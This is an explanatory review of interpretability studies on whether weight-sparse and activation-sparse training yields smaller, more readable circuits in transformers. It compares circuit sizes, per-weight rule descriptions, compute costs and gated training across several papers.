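A circuit can have fewer edges without having fewer neurons. For example, 20 inputs and 20 neurons have 400 edges between them in a dense layer, but might have only 25 in a sparse one. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online comment on the work, acknowledges that sparse weights lead naturally to sparse circuits if we treat neurons and channels as the features.

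Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it, and looked for the circuit of components needed to recognise each of 100 classes. These circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than those in the original dense model, but slightly more components. The dense model used 15.0% of its components for an average class, and the main pruned models used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

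Zhang pruned a model that had already learned to work with dense weights, while Gao and colleagues forced their models to learn with few connections from early on. Zhang's image result therefore doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result, but it shows that we can't assume fewer weights mean fewer neurons.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the language-model experiment but counted components instead of edges. On the two tasks that involved choosing pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a narrower margin.

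However, Drori also found that the search can construct circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 components.

Some circuits also behaved differently from the model they came from. Drori searched for circuits using sentences about two people of opposite genders, where the pronoun should match the first person. Many circuits predicted the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in those cases.

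Normalisation is part of the problem. Removing components shrinks the token vectors, and normalisation then scales up what is left, so a few components can replace many. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits became much larger. Zhang also had to limit the rescaling, because otherwise the pruned image models appeared to have smaller circuits.

Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training. Drori also set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence that at least one of Gao and colleagues' circuits describes the real model, but nobody has shown that the 16-fold difference remains with a stricter search.

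### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write at most 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

The researchers tested each rule by removing the weight and restoring it only where the rule applied. If this undid 90% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else undid only 10%, the rule scored 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the tokens. They then repeated the test on text the language model hadn't seen.

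| Model | Nonzero weights passing on one new sample (%) | Passing reliably on ten further samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model from Drori | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, 12–31% of weights in sparse models have a single verified description. Under the strictest test, the figures are lower, at 15.0% and 9.6%. The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one had more than six times as many weights that passed reliably. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models had higher percentages with all four the researchers tried.

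The result shows that connections in sparse models are often specific, but it does not show that a behaviour depends on few neurons. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights implement separate rules for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron that appears to have one function can therefore combine several narrower ones.

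### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers at once, so they can't skip much of that work when the zeros are scattered. Training also leaves many dead neurons, although the researchers tried to prevent this by keeping at least four nonzero weights per neuron.

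Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved the trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

One possible way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between their activations. In a first test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This method could help researchers study a few important behaviours in a larger model, but so far they have tried it only on small models and simple tasks.

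### More localised circuits without sparser activity

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) used sparsity only during training. They added gates to a model with about three million parameters and trained it on children's stories. The gates let through only the k neurons or attention units with the highest scores. At each step, the model predicted the next token twice, once with all units active and once with only the selected units. After training, the researchers removed the gates, which left an ordinary transformer.

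They then looked for the circuit that identifies who receives an object in sentences such as "Ben gave a ball to". The table covers the version that selected units separately in each block. The last column is an L1 norm, which Ferrao and colleagues use to measure sparsity, with a higher value meaning less sparsity.

| Units selected in training | Edges in circuit | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
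| No gates | 79 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 36 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 30 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 54 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 36 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

Circuits became smaller while the L1 norm rose, and individual neurons became slightly easier to describe. In another version of the model, the average score for neuron descriptions increased from 0.41 to 0.46.

This combination is possible partly because an L1 norm measures the size of values, not how many are zero. If one neuron outputs 3 and nine output zero, the norm is three times as large as when that neuron outputs 1, but activation sparsity is 90% in both cases. Ferrao and colleagues describe their norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another, and neither version counts how many neurons fire. Their results therefore don't establish that activation sparsity fell.

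The training method rewards the model for putting enough information into a few units, but it doesn't penalise the other units for firing when the gates are off. A single behaviour could therefore depend on fewer components even if total activity increased.

If the circuits really are more localised, concentration doesn't require sparse activity in the finished model. It may instead depend on requiring a few units to be enough during training. Sparsity could still be a cause, since the gates imposed it at every training step.

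The effect is uncertain. Stricter selection didn't consistently give smaller circuits. The gated models predicted text less well, with perplexity up to 22% higher across all versions. The search dropped any edge whose effect was below a fixed threshold, so if the gated models' predictions were also less confident, more of their edges could have been dropped without any change in how the models work.

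### Which kind of sparsity has the best evidence

The evidence that sparsity concentrates behaviour is strongest for forced weight sparsity. Only Gao and colleagues compared circuits across many tasks in sparse and dense models of similar loss, and Drori's counts of components partly support their findings. The evidence is weaker for feed-forward neurons, because both studies counted them together with other components or the edges between them.

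There is better evidence that limiting the number of active neurons makes each neuron readable. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, so other researchers could test whether sparse firing also reduces the number of neurons a behaviour needs. They could run the same circuit search on the sparse model and on the dense one with equal loss, which would take fairly few resources.

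None of these methods is weight decay. Gao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, but this value is also common in dense models, so it can't explain why 999 in 1,000 weights were zero. Ferrao and colleagues used no weight decay. The study of ViT-Tiny models varied weight decay but didn't measure how many neurons a behaviour needs. The experiments therefore show what strict limits on activity or connections can do, but they give no reason to expect the same from weight decay, which is much gentler.
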